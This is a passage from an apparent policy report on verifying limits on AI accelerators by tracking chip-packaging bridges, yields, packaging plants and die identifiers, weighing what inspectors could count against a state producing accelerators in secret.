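Inspectors would do better to ask the known bridge suppliers to declare their designs. Intel, TSMC and UMC could report how many of each bridge they made, and the packaging plants and substrate makers could report how many they received and used. If each package contained 11 bridges, a plant that received 1.1 million good ones should be able to account for 100,000 packages, or fewer if some bridges were scrapped or are still in stock. An ordinary material balance like this could reveal a diversion from a declared production line.

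The balance would need separate totals for each bridge design, because a package may combine several types and one type may go into several products. Bridges are also cheap compared with logic dies and HBM, so a plant might keep a large reserve. A surplus of 17,600 bridges would be enough for 1,600 accelerators but only 1.6 percent of the 1.1 million in this example. The inspectors would have to count the reserve to know that nobody had removed part of it.

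A state that ordered its bridges from an undeclared source would avoid this balance. To close that gap, inspectors would need access to the product records, mask files and scrap of every mature fab able to make a bridge. Most of these fabs would have no other connection to AI, and their owners would have to show inspectors the confidential designs of customers who make car parts, phones and military equipment. That burden would be out of proportion to the few boxes of wafers the inspectors were looking for.

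## How much yield loss and assembly difficulty do bridges add?

An undeclared producer might hide the bridge wafers, but would still have to build working packages from them. Yield is the share of parts that work. Bridges raise silicon yield because a small piece is less likely to contain a defect than a large one, but they can lower assembly yield because each bridge is one more part that must be placed precisely.

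A bridge that fails its test wastes a few square millimetres of cheap silicon, while a bad connection that appears after assembly can waste two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

### Defects in the silicon

Engineers often estimate silicon yield with the Poisson formula. If a wafer has an average of *D* fatal defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, the share of pieces of area *A* that have no defect is

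*Y* = exp(−*A*·*D*)

*A*·*D* is the average number of defects per piece. Suppose *D* is 0.02 per cm², or about 14 fatal defects on a 300 mm wafer. If TSMC's 2,494 mm² three-reticle test interposer were made of solid silicon, it would average half a defect, and about 61 percent of such interposers would be good. A 40 mm² bridge would average 0.008 defects, and about 99 percent would be good. At 200 mm², the yield would be 96 percent.

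The density of 0.02 is only an illustration, and a commercial interposer line needs a much lower one. For 98 percent of these interposers to work, the fab could allow at most about 0.0008 defects per square centimetre, or slightly more than one on every two wafers. Hou and colleagues list near-perfect yield on interposers several reticles in size among the main challenges of this kind of packaging, and they expect the small size of the bridges to help. Real yields are usually higher than the formula predicts, because it assumes that defects land independently. In practice they tend to cluster, and several defects on one piece spoil only that piece.

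Yield loss depends on testing as well as bridge size. Eleven bridges of 40 mm² have a total area of 4.4 cm². If the plant used them untested, about 8 percent of its packages would contain at least one bad bridge. If it tested them first, it would discard less than 1 percent of the bridges and lose no packages to faults the test can find.

In this example, defects would raise the number of interposer wafers needed for a million accelerators from 67,000 to about 110,000, but the number of bridge wafers only from 6,600 to about 6,700. Silicon defects therefore make bridges more attractive to a secret producer.

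### Many bridges, each of which has to work

The simplest model of assembly gives each bridge a probability *p* of being correctly placed and connected. If a package has *n* bridges and needs all of them, the share of packages that work is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per bridge | 11 bridges | 20 bridges | 30 bridges | 200 bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 36% | 21% | almost none |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 13% |
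| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 82% |

A plant that succeeds with 99 of every 100 bridges would lose about a tenth of its packages if each had 11 bridges, and about a quarter if each had 30. Bridge counts are rising. TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026) relays a report that Intel plans packages of 120 × 180 mm with more than 38 bridges by 2028. At 99 percent success per bridge, about 68 percent of packages with 38 bridges would work.

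To get 90 percent of its 20-bridge packages right, a plant needs to succeed with about 99.5 percent of the bridges. Getting 98 percent of the packages right requires succeeding with 99.9 percent of the bridges, which means eliminating four out of every five remaining bridge failures.

The model assumes that bridges fail independently and with the same probability. That is reasonable for a speck of dust under one bridge, but not for a warped substrate, which may ruin several bridges at once. Suppose that 1 percent of substrates are so warped that all 11 of their bridges fail, and every other bridge works. The success rate per bridge is then 99 percent, and the package yield is also 99 percent, not the 90 percent that the formula predicts. The formula is therefore too pessimistic when failures share a cause. It also leaves out failures unrelated to bridges, such as a crack in a logic die or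 a broken wire elsewhere in the substrate, which makes it too optimistic. The success rate per bridge, *p*, probably falls as packages grow, since larger ones are harder to keep flat.

Each bridge also depends on many joints. Eight HBM3 stacks have 8,192 data wires, with a joint at each end. For 98 percent of packages to have no bad joint among these 16,384, no more than about one joint in 800,000 can fail. HBM has some spare data connections, which relaxes the requirement a little.

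### What goes wrong during assembly

Placement error is the most obvious cause of yield loss. A bridge has to meet the contacts of two dies, so a slight rotation matters as much as a sideways shift. Rotating an 18 mm bridge by a twentieth of a degree moves each end by about 8 micrometres, almost a third of the 25-micrometre contact spacing that Intel is testing.

A bridge can also move after the machine has placed it. In CoWoS-L, the moulding compound shrinks as it hardens and can drag the bridges with it, a problem called die shift. In EMIB, the adhesive holds the bridge while resin flows around it. If all the bridges move the same way, the plant can shift the next wiring pattern to match, but with an ordinary mask it can't correct for bridges that have moved in different directions.

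EMIB is also sensitive to the depth of the cavity. If the cavity is too deep, the resin above the bridge is too thick, and the laser may fail to open a hole down to the pads. If it is too shallow, the bridge sits too high and the surface above it bulges. Intel's patent describes a 40-micrometre variation in substrate thickness, which is over half the thickness of the bridge.

The different bump sizes on an EMIB die also make assembly harder. If bump dimensions in Intel's test package scale with pitch, which ranges from 36 to 110 micrometres, the largest bumps contain almost 30 times as much solder as the smallest. A large bump can stretch across a gap that leaves a small one unconnected. Pressing the die down harder may close the gap, but it can also squeeze the large bumps into their neighbours. CoWoS-L avoids this problem because its dies have only microbumps.

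Warpage affects both methods. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of heating, and an organic substrate by about 15. TSMC's 5.5-reticle interposer would measure about 68 mm on a side if it were square. As the solder cools from 240 °C to room temperature, the substrate would shrink about 90 micrometres more than the silicon over the 34 mm from the centre to the edge. The bumps beneath an interposer that Hou and colleagues discuss are only 100 to 130 micrometres apart. Because the solder stops the parts from sliding past each other, the package bends, and the joints near the edge take much of the strain.

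How much a package bends depends on its temperature. On a 91 mm package with a lid, Hou and colleagues measured 65 micrometres of bending at room temperature and about 150 at 240 °C. On a version with three times as many logic dies and HBM stacks, and a stiffening ring instead of a lid, the bending stayed within 200 micrometres at room temperature and 120 at 240 °C. The package has to stay flat enough at the temperatures used to attach the dies and, later, to solder the finished package to a circuit board. The logic dies and HBM stacks also bend, each differently. The results were good for such a large package, but each of the longer durability tests covered only one or two samples, far too few to estimate a yield.

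Large interposers with fine bumps are also hard to clean. Soldering uses flux, a chemical that removes oxide from the metal, and the plant has to wash the residue out of a narrow gap several centimetres deep.

Full silicon interposers have some of these problems too. They also have to withstand heating on an organic substrate, and a large, thin sheet of silicon can break while a machine handles it. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) gives brittleness as the key limit on the size of CoWoS-S and notes that an organic interposer is less brittle. But it also reports that putting bridges inside an organic interposer creates a new mismatch, because the dies, bridges, interposer and substrate all expand by different amounts.

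### Why it matters when a fault appears

Once the epoxy under a die has set, removing the die without damaging the package is rarely practical. A fault that appears after this point therefore wastes everything on the package, including the HBM stacks, each of which contains many memory dies.

Yield loss wastes more dies at final assembly than at the EMIB substrate stage. A plant with a 70 percent substrate yield and a 98 percent assembly yield would get about 69 working packages from 100 substrates and waste the dies for one or two packages. If the two yields were swapped, the plant would still get about 69 working packages but would waste the dies for 29.

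TSMC builds the interposer before it attaches the dies, and a separate substrate supplier can be useful to Intel, because both arrangements let a plant reject bad parts early. Early tests still miss some faults. They can't check the joint between the bridge and a logic die, which the plant hasn't made yet, and a passive bridge may pass a simple electrical test but fail when the memory runs at full speed.

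### The yields that companies report

The published figures mostly come from the companies themselves or from analysts, and they measure different things.

| Packaging | Reported yield | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| EMIB, in mass production | Comparable to an ordinary package of equal complexity | Intel's statement about assembly in 2025 |
| EMIB-T, in development | 90% | Technology validation, according to Kuo in May 2026 |
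| CoWoS, 5.5 reticles | Above 98%, in some cases 99% | TSMC's statement about several customers' products in volume production |

Intel's first comparison is with flip-chip packages, the standard kind, in which the die sits face down on solder bumps on an organic substrate. The claim is plausible for the simpler EMIB packages that Intel has made since 2017, but Intel gives no number, and the claim is about assembly yield. Because the unusual steps in EMIB take place in the substrate factory, assembly yield could match an ordinary package's even if the factory discarded many substrates with badly embedded bridges.

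TrendForce took the 90 percent figure from the technology site Wccftech and applied it to EMIB in general. The day before, *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)*, by the supply-chain analyst, had described it as a validation yield for EMIB-T, which was still under development. A validation yield comes from trial packages built to test whether the technology works. Production yield may be higher as the plant gains experience, or lower if the real product is harder to build. Google had not yet settled some of its accelerator's specifications.

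Kuo considers a 90 percent yield very good for that stage, but expects going from 90 to 98 percent to be harder than reaching 90 was. He puts the industry's yield for ordinary flip-chip packages above 98 percent, and reports that Intel uses them as its benchmark. The calculation for 20 bridges supports his expectation. A plant at 90 percent has probably fixed the large, obvious faults, leaving rare ones that it must find and remove one at a time.

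Later reports are encouraging but add little detail. In August, *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) again put the yield of EMIB-T at 90 percent. The same day, *Intel EMIB yields hit target, MediaTek eyes 2028 ASIC ramp* (Liu, 2026) reported that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek was pleased with the EMIB yield for an accelerator due in 2028. According to Kwon, Lee Seok-hee, who runs Intel's packaging operations, said at the company's December briefing that substrate yield was ahead of its year-end target. GeekRadar points out that Intel did not disclose the share of working packages at the new 120 mm size.

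TrendForce reports that TSMC gave a yield of 98 percent for 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages at an industry summit in 2026. This is the strongest evidence that a plant can build large bridge packages reliably. The report doesn't name the type of CoWoS, but 5.5 reticles is well beyond the limit for a single silicon interposer, so it was most likely CoWoS-L. If such a package contains 20 bridges, a 98 percent yield means that no more than about one bridge in 1,000 fails. The statement doesn't specify which steps the yield includes, and no outsider has published a check of the figure.

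TSMC is therefore ahead of Intel's newest method, but the gap between 98 and 90 percent does not measure how much harder EMIB is than CoWoS-L, because TSMC's figure is for products it ships in volume and Intel's is for trials. In August 2026, TrendForce still considered EMIB's performance and reliability at scale unproven.

### Nvidia's trouble with Blackwell in 2024

Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, and Nvidia had trouble producing it. Nvidia confirmed only a flaw in the design of its own chip, although many accounts blame the bridge package.

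In early August 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay shipments by three months or more. On 28 August, Nvidia announced that it had changed the mask for the Blackwell GPU, its name for the logic die, to improve production yield. Fortune (2024) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang as saying "there were no functional changes necessary". In October, Huang said that the chip worked but a design flaw had made the yield low, and that "it was 100% Nvidia's fault", according to a Reuters report quoted in TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*. TrendForce's *Jensen Huang Clarifies No Tension with TSMC* (2024) adds that some early media reports had blamed TSMC, and that Huang credited TSMC with helping to fix the problem.

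The repair seems to have been fairly small. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell Overcomes Delays, as GB200 Reportedly Sets for December Mass Production* cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Nvidia changed six mask layers and did not have to submit a complete new design.

Patel and colleagues wrote on 4 August that CoWoS-L packages were warping because their parts expand at different rates, and that the bridges, especially those between the two logic dies, had to be placed very accurately. They also reported rumours of two redesigns, one of the bridges and one of the GPU's top metal layers and bumps. 3D InCites repeated the warpage claim but qualified it with "allegedly". Tom's Hardware also reported a redesign of the top metal layers.

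On the August earnings call, an analyst asked Huang whether Nvidia had changed the packaging as well. Huang spoke only about the mask and neither confirmed nor ruled out a packaging problem (Nvidia, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024).

Both accounts could be true. The top metal layers and bumps connect the die to the package, so Nvidia may have changed them to help the die withstand the package's bending. But a flaw in the die's own wiring would fit Huang's statements equally well. The rumoured bridge redesign has less support, because bridges are separate pieces of silicon with their own masks, and Nvidia confirmed a change only to the GPU's masks.

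Late deliveries are also poor evidence of low yield, because a lack of production capacity can cause them even when yield is perfect. Patel and colleagues attribute part of the shortage to a lack of CoWoS-L capacity, since TSMC was still building a new plant and converting its old CoWoS-S lines.

On the call, Nvidia attributed part of a fall in its profit margin to provisions for low-yielding Blackwell material, meaning stock it no longer expected to sell at full value. Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing puts the provisions at $908 million, about 3 percent of the quarter's $30 billion revenue. The sum may include other stock, so it is best read as an upper limit on what the problem cost.

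### How long experienced companies took

Intel took about three years to go from announcing EMIB in 2014 to mass production in 2017. TSMC's engineers presented a three-reticle CoWoS-L test package in 2023, and the company began production in 2024. About three years after the presentation, in 2026, TSMC announced yields above 98 percent on a much larger version. It had already spent more than a decade making CoWoS-S before it developed CoWoS-L.

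Even experienced companies have had slow starts with new versions of the technology. According to Kwon, Intel had shipped more than 150 million products that used its older EMIB or Foveros methods by December 2026. Yet its yield in trials of EMIB-T in spring 2026 was only 90 percent, and it plans volume production for 2027. In the Blackwell case, two of the industry's most capable companies needed about four months to get from the first public reports of a flaw to the expected start of mass production.

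These companies also make enough chips to learn from many failures. Nvidia and TSMC were aiming for more than a million Blackwell chips a quarter, according to Patel and colleagues. At that rate, making 1,600 chips takes about three and a half hours. A secret project that wanted only 1,600 would have far fewer failures to study.

But it would not need to, because the faults that matter most to a small producer are also the easiest to discover. A fault that spoils a fifth of the packages would be a serious problem, but it would probably appear within the first 14. A fault that spoils 1 percent is hard to find, since a plant has to build about 300 packages to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it once, but it would ruin only 16 packages in a batch of 1,600. If Kuo is right that the last few percentage points of yield are the hardest, a state that stopped at 80 or 90 percent would avoid most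 of the work.

The commercial timetables are therefore longer than a secret project would need, though it is hard to judge by how much. A mistake in a bridge's layout can ruin every package, and correcting it once found may take a new set of masks and another pass through the fab. A state whose engineers had never embedded a bridge could still spend a year or more getting its first package to work.

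### What a low yield would cost a secret project

A plant with an assembly yield of *Y* uses 1/*Y* sets of good dies for every working accelerator. The table shows the losses for a batch of 1,600 accelerators with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks each, assuming that every failure appears after the plant has attached the dies and that the plant can't recover any dies from a failed package.

| Assembly yield | Packages started | Logic dies wasted | HBM stacks wasted |
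|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1,633 | 66 | 264 |
| 90% | 1,778 | 356 | 1,424 |
| 74% | 2,163 | 1,126 | 4,504 |
| 50% | 3,200 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 25% | 6,400 | 9,600 | 38,400 |

The difference between 98 and 90 percent yield is 145 packages, which would hardly deter a government that had decided to break a treaty.

The loss is serious for a company. If Google ordered a million accelerators of this kind, the same difference would mean losing about 91,000 packages, with some 180,000 logic dies and 730,000 HBM stacks. Kuo reports that Google has become much stricter about costs. Kuo also reports that TSMC was waiting to see how many packages Intel could deliver before deciding how much advanced capacity to give Google's logic die, because it did not want to make scarce dies that nobody could package.

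#### Why low yield could be a real barrier

The bottom of the table gives some support to the view that assembly is a real barrier. At 50 percent assembly yield, the project would need twice as many logic dies and HBM stacks as it could use. A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 logic dies of 800 mm². The wasted logic dies alone would therefore fill at least 50 wafers from an advanced fab, compared with 11 wafers from a mature fab for the bridges in the working accelerators.

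Low yield would therefore hurt the project most by wasting logic dies and HBM, the parts that are hardest to replace. Only a few companies can make them, and inspectors would watch those companies closely under most of the proposed agreements. A state might hide one box of bridge wafers but be caught trying to obtain another 12,800 HBM stacks. If it was working from a fixed supply, such as a stockpile or a single diverted shipment, it would end up with only half the accelerators it had planned.

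A new producer's package yield could also start well below 50 percent. If 95 percent of bridges succeeded, which might be respectable for a first attempt, only 36 percent of packages with 20 bridges would work. Even Unimicron, with access to Intel's process, was still trying to raise the yield of its EMIB substrates in 2026.

#### Why a state might accept the loss

A state, however, can reduce yield loss in several ways that a commercial producer would dislike. The simplest is to build a smaller package. Nvidia planned to do this when it ran short of CoWoS-L capacity. Patel and colleagues describe the B200A, a version of Blackwell with one logic die and four HBM stacks, which TSMC could package with an ordinary silicon interposer.

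The same idea would help a producer that used bridges. One logic die and four stacks need only four bridges, while the two-die layout needs at least nine. If each bridge had a 95 percent chance of working, 81 percent of the small packages would work, compared with 63 percent of the large ones, and each failure would waste half as many logic dies and stacks. The project would lose about 730 logic dies and 2,900 HBM stacks to build 3,200 small accelerators, compared with about 1,900 logic dies and 7,500 stacks to build 1,600 large ones. The small accelerators would have slower connections to each other, but the H100 also has a single logic die, and companies have trained very large models on it.

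A state could also keep packages that a company would reject. If it built the large version and accepted packages with at most one dead memory connection and a working link between the logic dies, the usable share would rise from 63 percent to about 90 percent. This assumes that the logic dies can run with one memory stack switched off. Some of these accelerators would have an eighth less memory, which would complicate the software, but they would still be useful.

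Durability also matters less to such a project. Companies test packages through a thousand or more temperature cycles because customers expect them to run for years. But 1,600 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about a week, so a package that failed after six months would have lasted long enough. A cluster whose packages failed every day would still be hard to use.

A producer can do much of its learning before putting valuable dies at risk. Hou and colleagues filled out one of their test packages with dummy silicon, and TSMC's engineers checked the joints in another with simple chains of wires. A secret producer could practise in the same way with blank dies from a mature fab until most of its packages worked. This practice would waste substrates, bridges and time, but almost no HBM. It would not reveal every problem, because dummy dies don't produce heat or send signals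 at full speed.

#### How the two views compare

The case for accepting the yield loss is stronger for a batch of one or two thousand packages. A state with an established packaging industry could probably reach a usable yield by building practice packages, then absorb the remaining waste. Assembly would delay the project, perhaps by a year or more, and the state would have to obtain more logic dies and HBM than ended up in working packages. The delay and the extra parts could both help inspectors, but inspectors could not assume that the project would fail.

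The barrier is much higher at a larger scale. Producing a million accelerators at 50 percent yield would waste two million logic dies and eight million HBM stacks, a loss that no state could easily afford or hide. To produce that many, the state would need yields close to TSMC's and the years of volume production it took to reach them.

Neither argument applies to a state whose own companies already make bridge packages, so the states with the most advanced packaging industries face the smallest barrier. If such a state secretly ran extra shifts on a working line, or copied that line elsewhere with the same engineers, it would start with a process that was already debugged. An extra shift at a plant with a 98 percent yield would waste only about 33 packages in making the 1,600.

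## What else could inspectors count?

An agreement would require states to declare the plants that already assemble bridge packages, so inspectors would start there. They could count several things besides wafers at those plants and at the factories that supply them.

### Where companies assemble bridge packages

TSMC is by far the largest assembler. TrendForce reports that it runs ten advanced packaging facilities and has nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity every year for three years. Investors estimate that capacity could reach 220,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. The newest plants are in Chiayi and Tainan, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia has reserved more than 60 percent of the capacity for 2025 and 2026. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that CoWoS-L would account for 75 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by the end of 2026, with Nvidia, AMD and Meta among its users.

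TSMC also outsources some of its CoWoS work. CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) is named for its two main steps, attaching dies to interposers on a wafer and then mounting each module on its substrate. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, reports that the Taiwanese packager ASE is doing more of the on-substrate work. TrendForce cites a Korean press report that TSMC has now decided to outsource more of the chip-on-wafer step too. Separately, TrendForce reports that equipment suppliers expect ASE's own CoWoS capacity to more than triple, to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month.

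Intel assembles EMIB packages at Rio Rancho, New Mexico, where it opened a high-volume packaging plant in January 2024. It is also building a large complex in Penang, Malaysia. TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that the complex will sort and prepare dies as well as assemble them, using EMIB and Foveros. Construction is 99 percent complete. Kwon reports that Intel will spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation there over two years starting in 2027. Another new plant, PG18, began initial operation in 2026.

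Amkor is Intel's main outside assembler. *Amkor-Intel Partnership Expands EMIB Packaging Capacity* (Lizarraga, 2025) announced three locations for EMIB packaging, of which Korea was the first. *Intel Reportedly Taps Amkor's Songdo Facility for EMIB Packaging* (TrendForce, 2025) identifies the Korean site as Amkor's K5 plant in Songdo and describes the move as the first time Intel has outsourced EMIB packaging.

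Microsoft is the best-documented outside customer. Intel (2026) announced on 18 November that the two companies would work together on advanced packaging, and Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, describes Microsoft as the first company to commit publicly to EMIB. Microsoft's earlier Maia 100 and Maia 200 accelerators used CoWoS-S, according to 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026). If the agreement covers a future Maia, Microsoft will move from CoWoS-S, which a count of silicon interposers includes, to EMIB, which it misses. Kwon describes the agreement as covering Microsoft's AI chips, but GeekRadar points out that the announcement doesn't name a chip or a package, and the companies have not disclosed quantities.

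Kwon also lists Amazon Web Services and Cisco as customers of Intel's foundry business and reports that Intel supplied customers with more than 20 test chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Intel will handle about a quarter of the packaging for Nvidia's future Feynman accelerators.

AMD named a separate group of companies, ASE, SPIL and Powertech (PTI), as partners for its bridges. TrendForce relays a Taiwanese report that Powertech has developed a rival to CoWoS-L and won large orders from several unnamed American AI chip companies. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu also join several dies in one package, so an agreement that included China would have to add their plants to the list.

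### Does CoWoS have an alternative?

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that CoWoS has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. In late 2026, this is still true of scale. DIGITIMES forecasts that companies other than TSMC will package about 14 percent of high-end accelerators in 2027. That share is growing, since DIGITIMES put CoWoS-like packages, apparently those from outside packaging companies, at around 8 percent for 2025.

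Intel could increase the share quickly. Its finance chief said in early 2026 that it was close to signing packaging deals worth "billions per year". Tom's Hardware cites a Bernstein estimate that EMIB costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on an accelerator like Nvidia's Rubin. At $300 each, $1 billion would pay for more than three million packages, nearly as many as DIGITIMES expects from all of TSMC's competitors in 2027. But some of that money would probably pay for server processors, and Intel has only just started making its largest packages.

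The claim is harder to check for yield because TSMC's 98 percent and the 90 percent that Hess gave for EMIB-T measure different things, and there are no comparable public figures for ASE, SPIL or Powertech. TSMC is probably ahead, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

However, a packaging line can matter to an inspector without matching TSMC's scale. A line with 1 percent of the 140,000 wafers a month that investors expect from TSMC could package 1,600 three-reticle accelerators in just over two days. Most accelerators come from TSMC, but a small undeclared batch could come from any company with a working process.

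Koopmanschap and Barten's broader case for tracking accelerators depends on there being few packaging plants to watch, not on TSMC having a monopoly on packaging. There are more plants than they suggest, but still few enough to inspect.

### What each count would include

The table compares seven things that inspectors could count. "Fan-out bridges" are those of AMD and SPIL.

| What inspectors count | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L | EMIB | Fan-out bridges | Other products in the count |
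|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large multilayer substrates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Server processors, network chips |
| Substrates with cavities | No | No | Yes | No | Server processors that use EMIB |
| Bridge placements | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Server and desktop processors |
| Die attachments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most packages with several dies |
| Final tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all chips |
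| HBM stacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some network and programmable chips |
| Large logic dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Server processors, graphics cards |

#### Substrates

Each of these packages has one organic substrate, so a count of large substrates would include them all. It would also include CoWoS-R.

Few companies supply the substrates. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance from press reports, adds Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus of Taiwan to Intel's four main partners. It describes both companies and Unimicron as sold out, with orders booked two to three years ahead. If that is right, a large new buyer would have trouble getting substrates without the industry noticing. Inspectors could also check the substrate makers' figures against their purchases of resin film, nearly all of which comes from one Japanese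 company, Ajinomoto.

Package size doesn't distinguish an accelerator from a server processor. The package for Intel's largest Granite Rapids server processor covers more than 7,000 mm², while TSMC's three-reticle accelerator test package, at 70 × 76 mm, covers about 5,300 mm². A count of large substrates would therefore give a high upper limit on the number of accelerators. Inspectors would need to know the customer and design for each order to lower that limit.

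Counting substrates with cavities would be more specific. EMIB is the only method described so far that cuts into the substrate, apart from IBM's first version, which needs a trench, so this count would include exactly the packages that an interposer audit misses. A panel holds 16 of Intel's 120 mm substrates, so 1,600 accelerators would need at least 100 panels, and each panel would go through many steps in a specialised factory.

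Inspectors would have to see the panels before resin covers the bridges, or rely on the contacts left on the surface. In EMIB, the memory stacks sit directly on the substrate, and the closely spaced contacts above each memory bridge match the standard HBM layout. An inspector with a microscope could probably use them to count how many stacks a bare substrate would hold. Inspectors couldn't do this with a CoWoS substrate, which has only the larger contacts for the interposer.

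The same check would separate accelerators from many of Intel's own products. Clearwater Forest, a server processor, has 12 EMIB bridges that join compute, base and input/output dies, according to Tom's Hardware. It has no HBM, so counting cavities alone would group it with accelerators.

#### Placement, attachment and testing

Inspectors could also count bridge placements during assembly. Placement machines normally log each part they handle, and these logs would cover all the bridge methods. However, the machines are in different kinds of factories. TSMC places bridges in its packaging plants, while Intel's substrate suppliers probably place most EMIB bridges. The number of bridges per package also varies, so inspectors would need the package design to calculate the number of packages from the number of placements.

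Die attachments are more useful to count because every accelerator needs them, with or without bridges. A package with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks needs ten attachments. A log of these attachments would show which dies went into the same package, so inspectors could tell an accelerator from a processor without knowing how the dies connect.

Because TSMC outsources some packaging work, one company may attach the dies to the interposer and another may mount the module on a substrate. Inspectors who added both companies' output would count the same accelerator twice. They could instead count accelerators at the first step and compare the total with the number of modules that reached the second.

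In final test, after assembly, the plant puts the package in a socket, powers it up, and checks that the logic and memory work together at full speed. This is the first point at which inspectors could confirm electronically what a package contains, including how many HBM stacks respond. Testing may happen at a different company, and Zeng expects it to become one of ASE's next sources of growth. Test records are good evidence of what a declared plant produced. But an accelerator can run without a separate factory test, so missing records would not prove that a package was never made.

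#### Memory stacks and logic dies

Counts of HBM stacks and large logic dies cover every packaging method because AI chips need logic and fast memory however they are packaged. A designer who replaces an interposer with bridges, or one kind of bridge with another, still needs both.

Large logic dies and HBM stacks are much harder to make than bridges, and a mature fab that could produce a simple bridge could not produce either. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the three HBM makers as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A state with unlimited bridges would still need 3,200 large logic dies and 12,800 HBM stacks to build 1,600 Blackwell-type accelerators, plus replacements for any it lost during assembly.

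Both counts have gaps. HBM also goes into network chips and programmable chips, and some AI chips use other kinds of memory. A new HBM maker outside the agreement would add stacks that inspectors didn't know about. The count would also have to include stacks already mounted in packages. The American ban described in The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* covers only HBM shipped on its own.

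A rule that counted only large logic dies, meaning those near the reticle size, would miss processors built from several smaller dies. Microsoft built its Maia 300 accelerator, released in October 2026, this way, and Clearwater Forest spreads its computing over 12 dies. Inspectors could instead add up the area of all the advanced logic in a package, but they would then have to collect records for many small dies that go into ordinary products.

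### Identifying each logic die

Totals are not precise enough to reveal a small batch of accelerators. If each of the 26 million accelerators forecast for 2027 had eight HBM stacks, a batch of 1,600 would contain 12,800 stacks, or 0.006 percent of the total. Inspectors would do better to track individual dies, and modern processors already carry the identifiers needed for this.

*TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by Naci Cankaya, explains how the identifiers work. During wafer tests, the manufacturer records a number in the die by blowing tiny fuses in its circuits. The number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can later read it by connecting an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. Because a blown fuse can't be restored, someone could damage the number by blowing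 more fuses but couldn't change it to any number they chose without physically altering the silicon. That would require opening the package and would be likely to leave traces.

Identifiers are useful only if inspectors can compare them with a reliable list. Cankaya infers that TSMC must have one, because a foundry needs it to trace manufacturing faults, but TSMC has not confirmed this. If the list exists, an insider might alter it. Cankaya argues that someone with access to TSMC's databases could tamper with production records, and points to the detention of three people in Taiwan in August 2025 over the alleged theft of the company's process secrets.

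Cankaya therefore proposes that TSMC commit to its list cryptographically. For each die's record, TSMC would compute a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes. It would then combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remained, called the root. TSMC would publish the root and keep the records private. If anyone later changed or deleted a record, the list would no longer match the published root.

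TSMC could also prove that a particular die was on the list without showing the rest. It would give the inspector the die's record and one hash for each round of pairing, or about 25 hashes for a list of 20 million dies. The inspector could then recompute the root and compare it with the published one.

This method proves that a list hasn't changed since TSMC published the root, but not that the list was originally complete. Cankaya considers it far-fetched that TSMC would have made unrecorded chips before governments had a reason to want them. His view is reasonable for past production, but less so for an agreement that lasts many years or for a fab controlled by a state that wants to cheat.

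Inspectors could use the structure of the identifiers to partly check whether the records are complete. A wafer with 64 large logic dies should have 64 entries, including entries for dies that failed. If an entry were missing, or a lot of 25 wafers had records for only 24, inspectors could ask what happened to the missing die or wafer. This check would not reveal that an entire lot was missing, so they would also need the fab's count of wafer starts.

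A list from the fab also doesn't show where the dies went. Cankaya describes a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain adds a digital signature to the identifier when it passes the chip on. A packaging plant could sign for each logic die when it arrives and again when the finished package leaves. Zeng reports that ASE is doing more wafer testing, which is when the fuses are blown, so ASE might also have to help create the first record.

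HBM stacks can be tracked in a similar way, because the public standard includes a serial number that a tester can read. If inspectors found an undeclared accelerator, they could trace its logic and memory to the factories that made them, whatever kind of bridge joined the parts.

### Could a bridge carry an identifier?

A passive bridge has no transistors, which ordinary identifier circuits use to blow and read fuses. It could probably still carry another kind of identifier, though this is an inference from how fuses and bridges work. An active bridge has transistors, so it could carry the same kind of identifier as a logic die.

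The simplest option for a passive bridge is a visible code on its surface. The maker could laser-mark each bridge with its lot, wafer and position, and the machine that places the bridge could photograph the code. Resin or moulding compound would then cover the code, so nobody could read it without cutting open the finished package.

The maker could also give each bridge an electrical code by adding a row of thin metal links and cutting some of them with a laser, so that each link represents a one or a zero. A tester would read the code by checking which links still conduct. Eleven links could encode the position of a 40 mm² bridge on its wafer, five more could encode the wafer's place in a lot of 25, and another 24 could distinguish about 17 million lots.

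Without transistors, each of these 40 links would need its own contact, plus a shared one to complete the circuits. These 41 contacts are few compared with the 1,024 data wires of an HBM3 stack, but reading the code would require connecting them to something outside the bridge. An early EMIB bridge connects only to the dies above it, so the logic die would need a circuit to read the code. In a bridge with TSVs, the connections could run down through the substrate to the outside of the package.

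A code on each bridge would help a declared plant account for its bridges, but an undeclared maker would have no reason to add one. A missing code would be suspicious only if the agreement required every bridge to carry one and inspectors could examine the package. The identifier on the logic die is more useful because it comes from a factory that inspectors already have reason to watch.

### A material balance at a packaging plant

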